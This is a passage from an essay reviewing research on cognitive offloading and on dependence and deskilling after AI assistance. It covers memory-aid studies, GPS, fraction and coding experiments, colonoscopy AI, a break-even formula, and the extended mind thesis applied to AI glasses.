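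*Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) combines experiments on many kinds of memory task and finds that scores vary less from person to person when people can offload memory to an aid. If AI glasses had the same effect, people with good memories would have less of an advantage over colleagues who wore the glasses.

People remember less of what they offload. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), students copied arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet that showed the original or the copy, but never both together. Half the students could look back at the original immediately, and the other half had to wait two seconds each time. Students who didn't have to wait looked back more often and kept fewer pictures in mind at a time. They copied better but did worse on a surprise memory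 test at the end.

In a second experiment the students knew about the test, and those who offloaded more still remembered less. In a third, students who had to offload as much as possible but knew that a test was coming avoided almost all of the memory loss. Using the aid seems to harm memory less when people are also trying to learn.

The best-known experiments on this loss come from Sparrow, Liu and Wegner's *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). Participants typed trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Those who believed the computer would erase what they typed remembered more of it than those who believed the computer would save it. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a fact better than they remembered the fact itself. The researchers compared the computer to a partner in a couple, where one person remembers the birthdays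 and the other knows when the car needs servicing.

The 2011 paper made two separate claims, so attempts to repeat the work are easy to misread. The first claim was that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up. The second was that hard questions make people think of computers. The evidence for this was that, after difficult trivia questions, participants took longer to name the color of words like "Google" than of unrelated words.

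In 2018, Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including the one with colored words, which showed no clear effect in the first 104 people or in the full sample of 234. Sparrow objected that they had repeated words within the test and used outdated ones, such as AltaVista and Netscape, from the original 2006 list. Hesselmann then ran a German version with newer words, such as WhatsApp, and showed each word only once (*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, 2020). The results from 89 people were five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

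The claim about hard questions is in serious doubt, but neither of these studies tested memory for saved facts. Schooler and Storm (2021) did, in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*. They got the original result, with people remembering saved facts less well than deleted ones, only when a practice round had shown people that the computer saved files reliably. When practice showed that saving was unreliable, there was no sign of a difference.

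*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and reported a moderate average effect. That average isn't much help here, because it mixes memory tests with brain scans and measures of how highly people rate their own minds. Individual results ranged from a fairly large effect in one direction to an enormous effect in the other. The direct experiments on saved and deleted facts are better evidence.

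Schooler and Storm's result also complicates the formula for Cost, which treats the device's reliability, *p*, and the loss in unaided performance, *l*, as separate. If people stop memorizing only when they trust the device, improving *p* will also increase *l*, and the wearer will be less prepared on the rare day when the glasses fail. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* (2025) reports that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start.

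### Whether offloading frees the mind for other things

People who defend memory aids often say these tools free us to think about other things. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found some support for this in 2015. Students studied a list of words in one computer file, either saved the file or closed it without saving, then studied a second file. They remembered more of the second list when they had saved the first, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*. The researchers called this effect saving-enhanced memory.

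As with the Google effect, the benefit disappeared when students thought the file might not save. The benefit appeared when the first list had eight words but not when it had two, presumably because two words take up too little memory to interfere. Fellers reports that Runge and colleagues replicated the result and found that people also solved mathematics problems better after saving a list.

But the freed capacity doesn't always go to another task. In his own experiments, Fellers had people sort words into categories while watching for two special cues, and gave some of them reminders for one of the cues. The reminders didn't help them notice the other cue, and sometimes made them worse at it. One possible reason is that a reminder on the screen needs some attention itself, whereas a saved file is out of sight. Another is that there was little capacity to free, since in his first experiment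 people who had only one cue to remember did no better than people who had two. Researchers would have to measure whether someone who lets AI glasses keep track of her appointments has more attention left for the conversation she is in.

Fellers and Storm also tested what happens when reminders stop, in a study that Setionago (2026) describes in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*. Students did a word task and had to remember two extra instructions, such as pressing the space bar for any word with three syllables. Some saw a reminder of one instruction in bold text and almost never forgot that instruction. Everyone then repeated the task without reminders. Students who had seen the reminder now remembered less than those who had not, and a second experiment with 280 people gave the same result.

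The students with reminders hadn't necessarily lost any ability, but they had missed something the others learned through practice. This is dependence rather than deskilling, which is the loss of an ability a person already had. A tool can therefore create dependence without eroding any ability, as long as people who manage without it are improving.

These experiments support causal conclusions because the researchers decided who got the aid. But they were short, and many participants were students. The experiments show that people learn less about a particular list or task when a tool remembers it for them. Gilbert and colleagues think fears of lasting mental decline are overstated, since they rest on this kind of short-term evidence. They also point out that going without a useful aid does harm, especially to someone whose memory is already failing.

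### What older technologies do over the years

Satellite navigation is probably the best older technology for studying long-term effects, because millions of drivers have used it for years and researchers can test how well people find their way. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in between.

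In *Silicon Valley's Mythology of Human Amplification*, an essay in The Third Hemisphere, Tim Requarth says GPS use caused the decline. Dahmani and Bohbot's study can't establish that, because nobody assigned the drivers to use GPS, and people may use it more because they are getting worse at finding their way. The heavier users didn't think they had a poor sense of direction, which is some evidence against this explanation, but people can be wrong about that, as Gilbert's players were about their memory. The sample of thirteen people is also very small. Requarth cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 23 studies that links GPS use with a worse sense of direction and poorer knowledge of the surroundings, but these are also correlations and don't show which came first.

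Another study that Requarth describes suggests a plausible mechanism. People found their way through a simulation of London streets while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, rose at more complex junctions when they chose their own route, but not when they followed directions. This shows that drivers who follow directions miss some mental exercise on that trip, but it doesn't show that the hippocampus gets weaker over the years.

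Requarth also retells an account by Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs of Inuit hunters in Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic, who began using GPS in the 1990s. The hunters had learned over many years to steer by the wind and the shapes of snowdrifts. During a search for a missing traveler in a blizzard, an elder realized that the GPS was leading the party toward dangerous ice and guided them by the old methods. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows how a loss of skill can build up across generations. The elder noticed the mistake because he had learned to navigate before GPS arrived, and a young hunter who has always had it may never learn enough to do the same.

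Among older adults, using digital technology is linked to better cognitive health. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults, whose average age at the start was almost 69. People who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment than people who didn't. In studies that followed people over time, users' rate of cognitive decline was 26% lower. The link remained after the researchers accounted for education, health and income.

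These findings are hard to reconcile with "digital dementia", the idea that years of using computers wear down the mind. If technology did severe and general damage, you would expect its users to be doing worse. But the studies don't show that technology protects anyone either. Someone in the early stages of dementia may give up a computer because it has become confusing, and statistical adjustments can't fully remove that problem. Gong and Yang cite a 2009 randomized trial in which older people learned to use the internet for the first time. It found no effect on their mental abilities, so some of the advantage in the larger studies may come from the kind of people who use computers.

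Using a computer can also add mental work instead of offloading it. An older person who learns to make video calls takes on a new mental task and may have more conversations as a result. AI glasses could have similar benefits for people who use them to join in more. They could also spare wearers the effort of learning how devices work, since they only have to ask.

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025), Castelo and colleagues randomly assigned 467 people to block the internet on their phones for either the first or second half of a four-week experiment. Participants could still call, text, and go online on a computer. Blocking mobile internet improved their scores on a test of sustained attention by about as much as ten years of aging would lower them. Many participants didn't keep the block on for the full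 two weeks, so the effect of going without mobile internet for that long may be larger.

Because the researchers assigned the blocking at random, its effect on attention is much easier to interpret than the link between GPS and spatial memory. But they can't tell which part of the mobile internet was responsible. Blocking it removed the maps and search engines that people use for offloading, but also social media, videos and games. Participants also had more time for exercise and seeing friends, which may have helped. So the trial doesn't show that looking things up harms attention. AI glasses might even help attention if a spoken answer keeps someone from taking out her phone and staying on it for half an hour, but they could harm it if they show her every notification.

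None of this shows that years of offloading weaken memory or reasoning in general. A trial long enough to find out would be hard to run, because few people would agree to give up GPS navigation for a decade, and those who did would probably still use it when they got lost.

### What changes when the tool is worn

Wearing an aid makes it easier to use, and small differences in effort affect how often people use one. *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading* (2023) reports that people set fewer reminders when doing so took more physical effort. The effect was largest when people had a moderate amount to remember, which the researchers had not expected. They suspect that effort matters most when people are unsure whether they need help. Price may have a similar effect. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026),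 people asked for about twice as many hints for logic puzzles when the hints were cheaper, although the statistical evidence for that difference was weak.

The few seconds that glasses save may be more important than they seem. In Ren and Lu's experiment, recording a detail took about five seconds less with glasses than with a phone. A two-second wait made the students in Grinschgl's experiment look back less and remember more. The delay in getting out a phone may therefore help its owner by giving her time to remember the name or date herself. If asking takes almost no effort, she will probably ask about more things she would have remembered with a little trying, and those are the cases in which trying is useful practice.

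The easier aid may still be better for someone in a hurry or with a poor memory. The wearer can still choose to try her own memory first.

Proactive assistance can take away the choice between using memory and using a tool. If the glasses show a colleague's name as soon as he walks in, the wearer has no chance to try to remember it. Risko and Gilbert's definition of offloading requires an action, so she hasn't offloaded the task unless putting the glasses on that morning counts as one.

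Automatic help has an advantage for people who misjudge their memory. The overconfident older adults in Gilbert's game set too few reminders, and glasses that gave reminders unprompted could help them even if they didn't recognize the problem. In the 2026 meta-analyses, aids improved performance more when experimenters required them than when people could choose whether to use them.

But Fellers and Storm's reminders worked much like proactive glasses. The students didn't ask for the reminders or decide when they needed them. They almost never forgot the instruction while the reminder was there, and they did worse than everyone else when it was gone. Grinschgl's third experiment suggests that a wearer could avoid much of this loss if she meant to learn the names anyway, but she would have to keep making that effort while wearing glasses she may have bought to avoid it.

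## What people can do once the AI is taken away

When Fellers and Storm took away their students' reminders, the students forgot to press the space bar. AI can take over bigger tasks, such as solving an equation, writing a program or spotting a growth in a patient's bowel, so losing it may affect people more. Researchers have tested this by giving people AI, taking it away, and comparing how they then perform with how people who never had it perform, or with their own earlier scores.

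### What "dependence" can mean

Suppose an export company's AI assistant stops working for a day, and four salespeople have to write to customers in Spanish on their own. Ana wrote good Spanish two years ago, but she has let the assistant write it ever since and can no longer do it herself. Ben joined after the company bought the assistant and never learned Spanish. Carla knows enough Spanish to write her email, but after two slow sentences she puts it off until the next day. Dev writes his email without much trouble, though he complains about having to do it.

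AI has affected the four differently, though their manager might say they have all become dependent on it. Ana has lost a skill, which is called deskilling. Ben never learned it, though he might have if he'd had to write his own emails. Carla still has the skill but gives up sooner than she used to. Dev merely prefers the tool and isn't strictly dependent on it, because he does as well without it as someone who never had it.

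A poor score without AI could mean that someone is like Ana, Ben or Carla. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what people could do beforehand and whether they tried.

People's preference for working with AI is easier to observe than their ability to work without it. In the first pilot study for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway. After stronger warnings, about 25% still did. They were crowd workers doing an online task for pay, so they had good reason to finish quickly. Their cheating shows that they liked having AI, but not how well they could have managed without it.

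### Giving up on fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recorded both whether people got problems right and whether they tried.

In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and building up to problems with three steps. Just over half of them had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their score.

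On those last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. The AI group also skipped nearly twice as many.

Part of that gap comes from a flaw in the design. The researchers wanted to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. But people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had AI. Removing the weakest people mainly from the group that worked alone would have made the AI group look worse even if the AI had had no effect.

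Liu and colleagues point out this problem and fixed it in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude, which removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and took it away when the other group lost the AI, so that both groups lost something. A third experiment, with 201 people, used reading comprehension questions instead of fractions.

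| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

With the flaw corrected, the gap in fractions shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. It was still larger than chance would easily explain, and it held up among people who had got all three easy problems right. The rise in skipping was not statistically significant in that experiment, although it was in the other two.

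The researchers counted a skipped problem as wrong, so some of the lost marks come from people who didn't try. In each experiment, the extra skips are about half the size of the gap in solved problems. Some of the people who skipped would have got the answer wrong anyway, so giving up probably explains less than half of the gap.

Very few of these adults can have forgotten how to add fractions in ten or fifteen minutes, so this isn't deskilling. The people without AI had just done eleven problems by hand and were warmed up, while many in the AI group had been copying. That puts the AI group somewhere between Ben and Carla.

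Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel like too much. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. People may also have been annoyed at losing the sidebar, and they had little reason to keep trying with no money at stake. The test came immediately afterward, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours.

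### Hints and answers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people who had been given AI how they had used it. The 61% who said they mostly got answers from it solved 65% of the last three problems, which they worked on without AI. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Those who had mostly got answers skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications.

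People chose for themselves how to use the AI, and those who chose hints may have been keener or better at fractions to begin with, so the results don't establish that hints are safe and answers harmful. It is somewhat reassuring that the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but such easy problems are a poor test of who will cope with hard ones.

The remaining 12%, who had the AI but said they didn't use it, solved 89% of the last problems, compared with 77% for people who were never offered AI. Both groups had practiced unaided, and an unused sidebar is unlikely to have taught anyone fractions. More likely, people who were already good at fractions chose not to use it, which would mean that the people who asked for answers were weaker on average from the start. The AI probably caused some of their 12-point shortfall, but this comparison can't show how much.

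### Learning less to begin with

Adults doing fractions mostly use what they already know. People who are still learning have more to lose, because the work AI does for them may be what would have taught them.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest trial, which took place at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms spent four 90-minute sessions on mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practiced with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a version that drew on their teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their usual materials, such as the textbook.

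KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but then scored 17% worse on a test without AI. A tutoring version of the chatbot raised practice scores by 127%, but its users did no better on the test than students who had practiced without AI. Practice scores with AI were therefore a poor guide to what students had learned. The students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had fallen behind.

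This is good evidence for Ben's kind of dependence, because the topics were part of the students' course and the researchers decided which version each classroom got. But it comes from one school and a chatbot that is now three years old. A newer model would make fewer mistakes in its explanations, but copying its answers would also work more often.

In their main experiment, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 working programmers who knew Python to write two short programs with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full. Then everyone took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI. People who had used the assistant scored about four points lower, a difference the researchers put at 17%. They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some of them spent up to eleven minutes dealing with the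 assistant. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, or in its fellows program, so they had no obvious commercial reason to hope for this result.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. In the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin saw that people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This was unpleasant at the time, but they seem to have learned from it.

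The recordings also showed large differences among the people who used AI. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz. The four who had the AI do everything finished fastest and averaged 39%. Four others kept asking it to check or repair their code, and they were the slowest of all and averaged 24%. The best result, 86%, came from people who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood. But only two people did that, and as with the fractions, nobody assigned them to do it.

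Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the task, so it measures what people learned in an hour, not how a year of AI-assisted work affects a programmer. Liu and colleagues mention a longer trial by Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework showed a lasting disadvantage in what they remembered.

Wu and colleagues' study of cheap and expensive hints found the same thing on a smaller scale, using logic puzzles. Its 124 participants put six objects in order using five clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object. People who never asked for help almost doubled their speed between the first stage and the last. In the final stage all the groups were equally accurate, but people who'd had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people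 who'd had none. The people who'd had cheap help had still improved since the first stage, just by less, so they hadn't lost any ability they started with.

Wu and colleagues also measured how long people worked on each puzzle before asking for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved more, while how often they asked made no difference once the researchers controlled for this time and for initial ability. The link with time spent working alone was only a weak association, but it fits Fasoli's example of the traveler who works out the route first and checks the navigator afterward.

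The best-known study in this area is probably also the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had trouble quoting from essays they had just written. In a later session, some of them wrote without ChatGPT and still seemed less engaged than people who had written without either tool from the start.

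None of these findings is evidence that ChatGPT damaged anyone's ability to write. Only 18 people took part in the later session, and Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples. The people who had just lost ChatGPT were also writing alone for the first time in the experiment, while the comparison group had already done so three times. Weaker connectivity doesn't necessarily mean worse thinking, since the brain may work less hard when a task is easy. The trouble with quoting is more convincing, but it's unsurprising that people can't recite sentences they didn't write.

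### Losing a skill

To find people like Ana, researchers need experts whose performance was already being measured before the AI arrived, such as hospital doctors who perform colonoscopies. These doctors guide a camera through the bowel and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the same video and mark anything suspicious on the screen. Clinics track the share of examinations in which each doctor finds at least one adenoma, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

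*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI software at the end of 2021. The clinics switched the software on or off according to the date. In the three months before it arrived, 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648 patients examined with it off. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

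A drop of 6 percentage points would matter a great deal to patients if AI caused it. But the researchers compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The later patients were a little younger, though the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, but these are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a change.

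A longer Norwegian trial didn't find the same loss. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimeters.

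| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. Six doctors found fewer polyps afterward, five found more and two found about the same number, which is roughly what chance would produce.

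This is only partly reassuring. The experienced doctors got no benefit from the software, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were also improving with practice over about two years, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the final stage.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference between the two studies. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the final measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Perhaps doctors who know that the software will be back tomorrow look a little less carefully today, and recover once they know it has gone for good. In that case the Polish doctors hadn't lost their skill and were more like Carla than Ana.

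If so, the Polish study is the better guide to everyday life with AI glasses. Few owners will give them up for months, but many will have a battery run out during the day and have to manage without them until they can recharge.

### Help that preserves the practice

In some experiments, people have performed better after AI assistance than before it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people learning mathematics. Those who got hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. The gains from ChatGPT's hints did not differ significantly from the gains from hints written by human tutors.

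The Turkish trial, in which students with the AI tutor did no better on the test, may differ from the hint experiment because of its comparison group. The students without AI in Turkey still had their usual resources, while the comparison group in the hint experiment had no help. AI hints may be much better than nothing and about as good as an ordinary lesson. A well-designed AI tutor can occasionally do better than an ordinary lesson. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues mention one that outperformed active learning in a classroom after its designers instructed it to follow good teaching practice.

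Colonoscopy training has also produced an encouraging result. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better in their later independent work than doctors who had trained in the usual way. The AI's marks on the screen may show beginners what to look for. However, the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could have made the difference.

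In August 2026, Maier and colleagues tested whether people could keep unrestricted AI and still learn (*Designing Against Deskilling*). In their experiment, 704 people in Britain did ten fraction problems for practice and then six alone as a test. The AI assistant gave guidance by default and gave the answer only when someone explicitly asked for it. The researchers registered their predictions and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterward.

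People who'd had this assistant solved 62% of the test problems, and people who'd had no AI solved 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of the people with the assistant ever asked it for a complete answer, whereas 61% of Liu and colleagues' participants had used theirs mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues think having to ask explicitly put some people off. They may be right, but their experiment's margin of error also includes a loss as large as the one Liu and colleagues found.

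After each practice problem, some participants also got a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice about their own understanding next time. The messages never included advice to use the assistant less. The feedback roughly halved the odds that participants would ask for a complete answer and raised their odds of solving a test problem by about half. It seems to have worked by breaking a habit. People who asked for one answer asked for the next one 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it.

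The evidence for better test scores is borderline. It passes the usual threshold only because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect and tested only for that direction. The best-scoring group, which had feedback and no other intervention, solved 67% of the test problems, about the same as people who'd had no AI. So the feedback may prevent a loss, but this result gives no reason to expect it to make people better at fractions than ordinary practice does.

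Maier and colleagues also tried rewarding effort. Some people earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if the AI had supplied an intermediate result, and 1 if it had given them the whole answer. They used the assistant less for every kind of help, including kinds that might have taught them something, and did no better on the test. The points had no cash value, which probably weakened the incentive.

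Across the groups with AI, people who were less confident about working without it asked for more answers and scored lower on the test. This pattern makes Liu and colleagues' comparison of hints and answers hard to interpret. It also means that the people who most need practice are the most likely to let the AI do the work for them.

### How often the AI has to be there

Scores like these can go straight into the earlier formula for the Cost premise. Let *a* be a person's score with AI, *d* the score of a dependent user whose AI is missing, and *u* the score of someone who never used it. The gain *g* is then *a* − *u*, the loss *l* is *u* − *d*, and the user comes out ahead on average when *p*, the share of the time that the AI is available, is high enough:

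*p* > (*u* − *d*) / (*a* − *d*).

In Liu and colleagues' corrected experiment, *u* = 0.77 and *d* = 0.71. If people solve 95% of problems with AI, the break-even point is 0.06 / 0.24, or 25%. Someone's AI must therefore work more than a quarter of the time for them to do better, on average, than if they had never started using it.

| Whose unaided score | *d* | AI must be available |
|---|---|---|
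| Everyone who'd had AI | 0.71 | 25% of the time |
| People who asked for hints | 0.76 | 5% of the time |
| People who asked for answers | 0.65 | 40% of the time |

The last two rows are rough because the people who asked for answers were probably weaker to begin with. Maier and colleagues' experiment gives a similar overall result without an invented value for *a*. Participants with AI solved 77% of the practice problems. They scored 62% on the test, compared with 65% for people without AI, so the break-even point is 20%. This figure is no more precise than the other, because the practice problems were slightly easier than the test and the three-point loss may not be real.

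For the live AI on Meta's 2025 glasses, *p* was about one eighth. With the first set of numbers, their owner would average 0.74, compared with 0.77 for someone who never bought them. If the owner also uses a phone, so that AI is available 95% of the time, the average rises to 0.94, well above that baseline. On these figures, the losses researchers have measured so far are much too small to cancel the gain for most people.

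However, AI may be unavailable when people need it most. For example, a storm can knock out the phone network and cause emergencies at the same time. If AI is available 95% of the time, an hour without it would have to matter 57 times as much as an hour with it before the user fell behind. That is very unlikely for someone drafting emails, but it is possible for a doctor with a bleeding patient or a hunter in an Arctic blizzard.

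The formula treats the score with AI as fixed, although it depends partly on whether the user can catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI gets one answer in ten wrong, and people check every answer (which they may not do in practice) and catch an error as often as they could have solved the problem themselves. Someone with an unaided score of 0.77 would let through 2.3 wrong answers in every hundred, and a dependent user with a score of 0.71 would let through 2.9. Both would still get more than 97% of answers right, but the dependent user would make about a quarter more mistakes. Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost the most ground in finding errors, the skill they would need to check the AI's work.

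Finally, a loss can grow. If years of use lowered *d* from 0.71 to 0.59, the break-even point would double to 50%. If *d* stayed at 0.71 but the person without AI kept improving until *u* reached 0.85, it would rise to 58%. But people might recover quickly after a few days without AI, as the Norwegian doctors perhaps did. Nobody has yet followed regular users of AI chatbots for years alongside similar people who never used them, so the long-run values are guesswork.

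### From chatbots to glasses

The people in these experiments used chatbots on a computer or software on a hospital screen, and none wore AI glasses. The nearest thing to a test of lost skill with glasses is the CrossSense study, which assessed people with dementia an hour after they used the glasses and measured what they had gained.

Glasses would probably make copying easier. Some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers spent several minutes writing a single question to the AI, rereading the instructions and rewording what they wanted to ask. The researchers suspect that this helped the programmers understand the task, and that people would learn even less from an AI they didn't have to write to. Someone wearing glasses can look at a problem and ask, "What's the answer?" This is much like using Liu and colleagues' sidebar, which already had the problem and its solution, and less like using Maier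 and colleagues' assistant, which gave only guidance until people asked for more.

The colonoscopy software is the best available model for proactive assistance. It marks things in the doctor's view without being asked, as glasses with a display could do for a tea picker or an electrician. The Polish result suggests that even experts with decades of practice can become less watchful when they get used to such marks, but the Norwegian result suggests that the effect is small or wears off.

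Much of what people ask their glasses, though, isn't practice for anything. A tourist who uses her glasses to translate a menu on a weekend in Lisbon wouldn't have learned Portuguese from it anyway, so she loses nothing. The risk is greater for a trainee electrician who asks which wire to connect, because in two years people will expect him to know. He could ask for a hint first, but with a customer waiting he will probably ask for the answer.

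A company could find out how much this matters by using the Polish clinics' on-and-off schedule. It would give glasses to a random half of its trainees, switch off the AI on randomly chosen days, and compare their work on those days with the other trainees' work. If it also recorded which tasks people gave up on, and tested everyone again after a month without AI, it could tell whether the trainees had failed to learn the work or had just got used to not trying.

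## Whether a device can be part of its user's mind

A company that switches off its trainees' glasses to see what they can do on their own assumes that the glasses are not part of the trainees' minds. Some philosophers would question this. If a device has become part of how someone thinks, testing them without it is like testing them with part of their brain switched off. A poor result in either test wouldn't show that they had been relying too much on the missing part.

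This reply to the Cost premise draws on the extended mind thesis, the view that an external object can be part of a person's mind when it plays the right role in their thinking. Philosophers still debate the argument Clark and Chalmers gave for it in *The extended mind* (1998). According to a footnote in the paper, Clark believed the thesis more strongly than Chalmers did.

### Inga, Otto and the notebook

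Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in your head takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about a third of that, and players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. The button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that it lies outside her skull.

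From this they conclude that if something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. Philosophers now call this the parity principle.

Their best-known example extends this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the address was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

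Nobody explains Inga's walk by mentioning her beliefs about her memory. If Otto believed only that the address is in his notebook, as a skeptic could say, every explanation of what he does would need an extra step about the notebook.

Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga keeps her beliefs overnight even though she can't consult her memory while asleep. Otto also has to look at a page to find what Inga would simply remember. Clark and Chalmers reply that the robot in *The Terminator* sees its memories as text in its field of view, and surely still remembers things. That was science fiction in 1998, but it fairly describes glasses with a display. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* extends the idea to HoloLens, a headset that shows holograms in front of the wearer.

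### Four conditions, applied to glasses

Clark and Chalmers don't think that every handy object is part of its owner's mind. They list four features of Otto's notebook that make it a clear case:

- Constant presence: when the notebook might be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
- Easy access: he can get the information without difficulty.
- Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he reads without checking it.
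- Past endorsement: he accepted the information at some earlier time, and wrote it down for that reason.

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed stored information in the past for it to count as a belief, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They thought at the time that the internet would fail several of their conditions for most people.

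AI smart glasses can retrieve a stored record of the wearer's past, such as what a colleague said about a deadline, or generate a new answer when she asks, such as an opinion on whether a contract is fair. Records and new answers differ greatly in how well they meet the conditions for being part of her mind.

| Condition | Stored record of the wearer's past | Newly generated answer |
|---|---|---|
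| Constant presence | Only if the glasses were recording at the time | Only if she habitually asks before acting |
| Easy access | Usually, after a few seconds | Usually, after a few seconds |
| Automatic endorsement | Often reasonable | Risky |
| Past endorsement | Only for what she chose to save | No |

Current glasses do poorly on constant presence. The researchers who wore VisionClaw, the glasses with an AI agent, used it for about half an hour a day, whereas Otto uses his notebook for everything. They do better on access. Answers took several seconds, but Clark and Chalmers allow for slow retrieval. In their example, Inga's friend Lucy has a memory that works less efficiently than most people's, but she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street.

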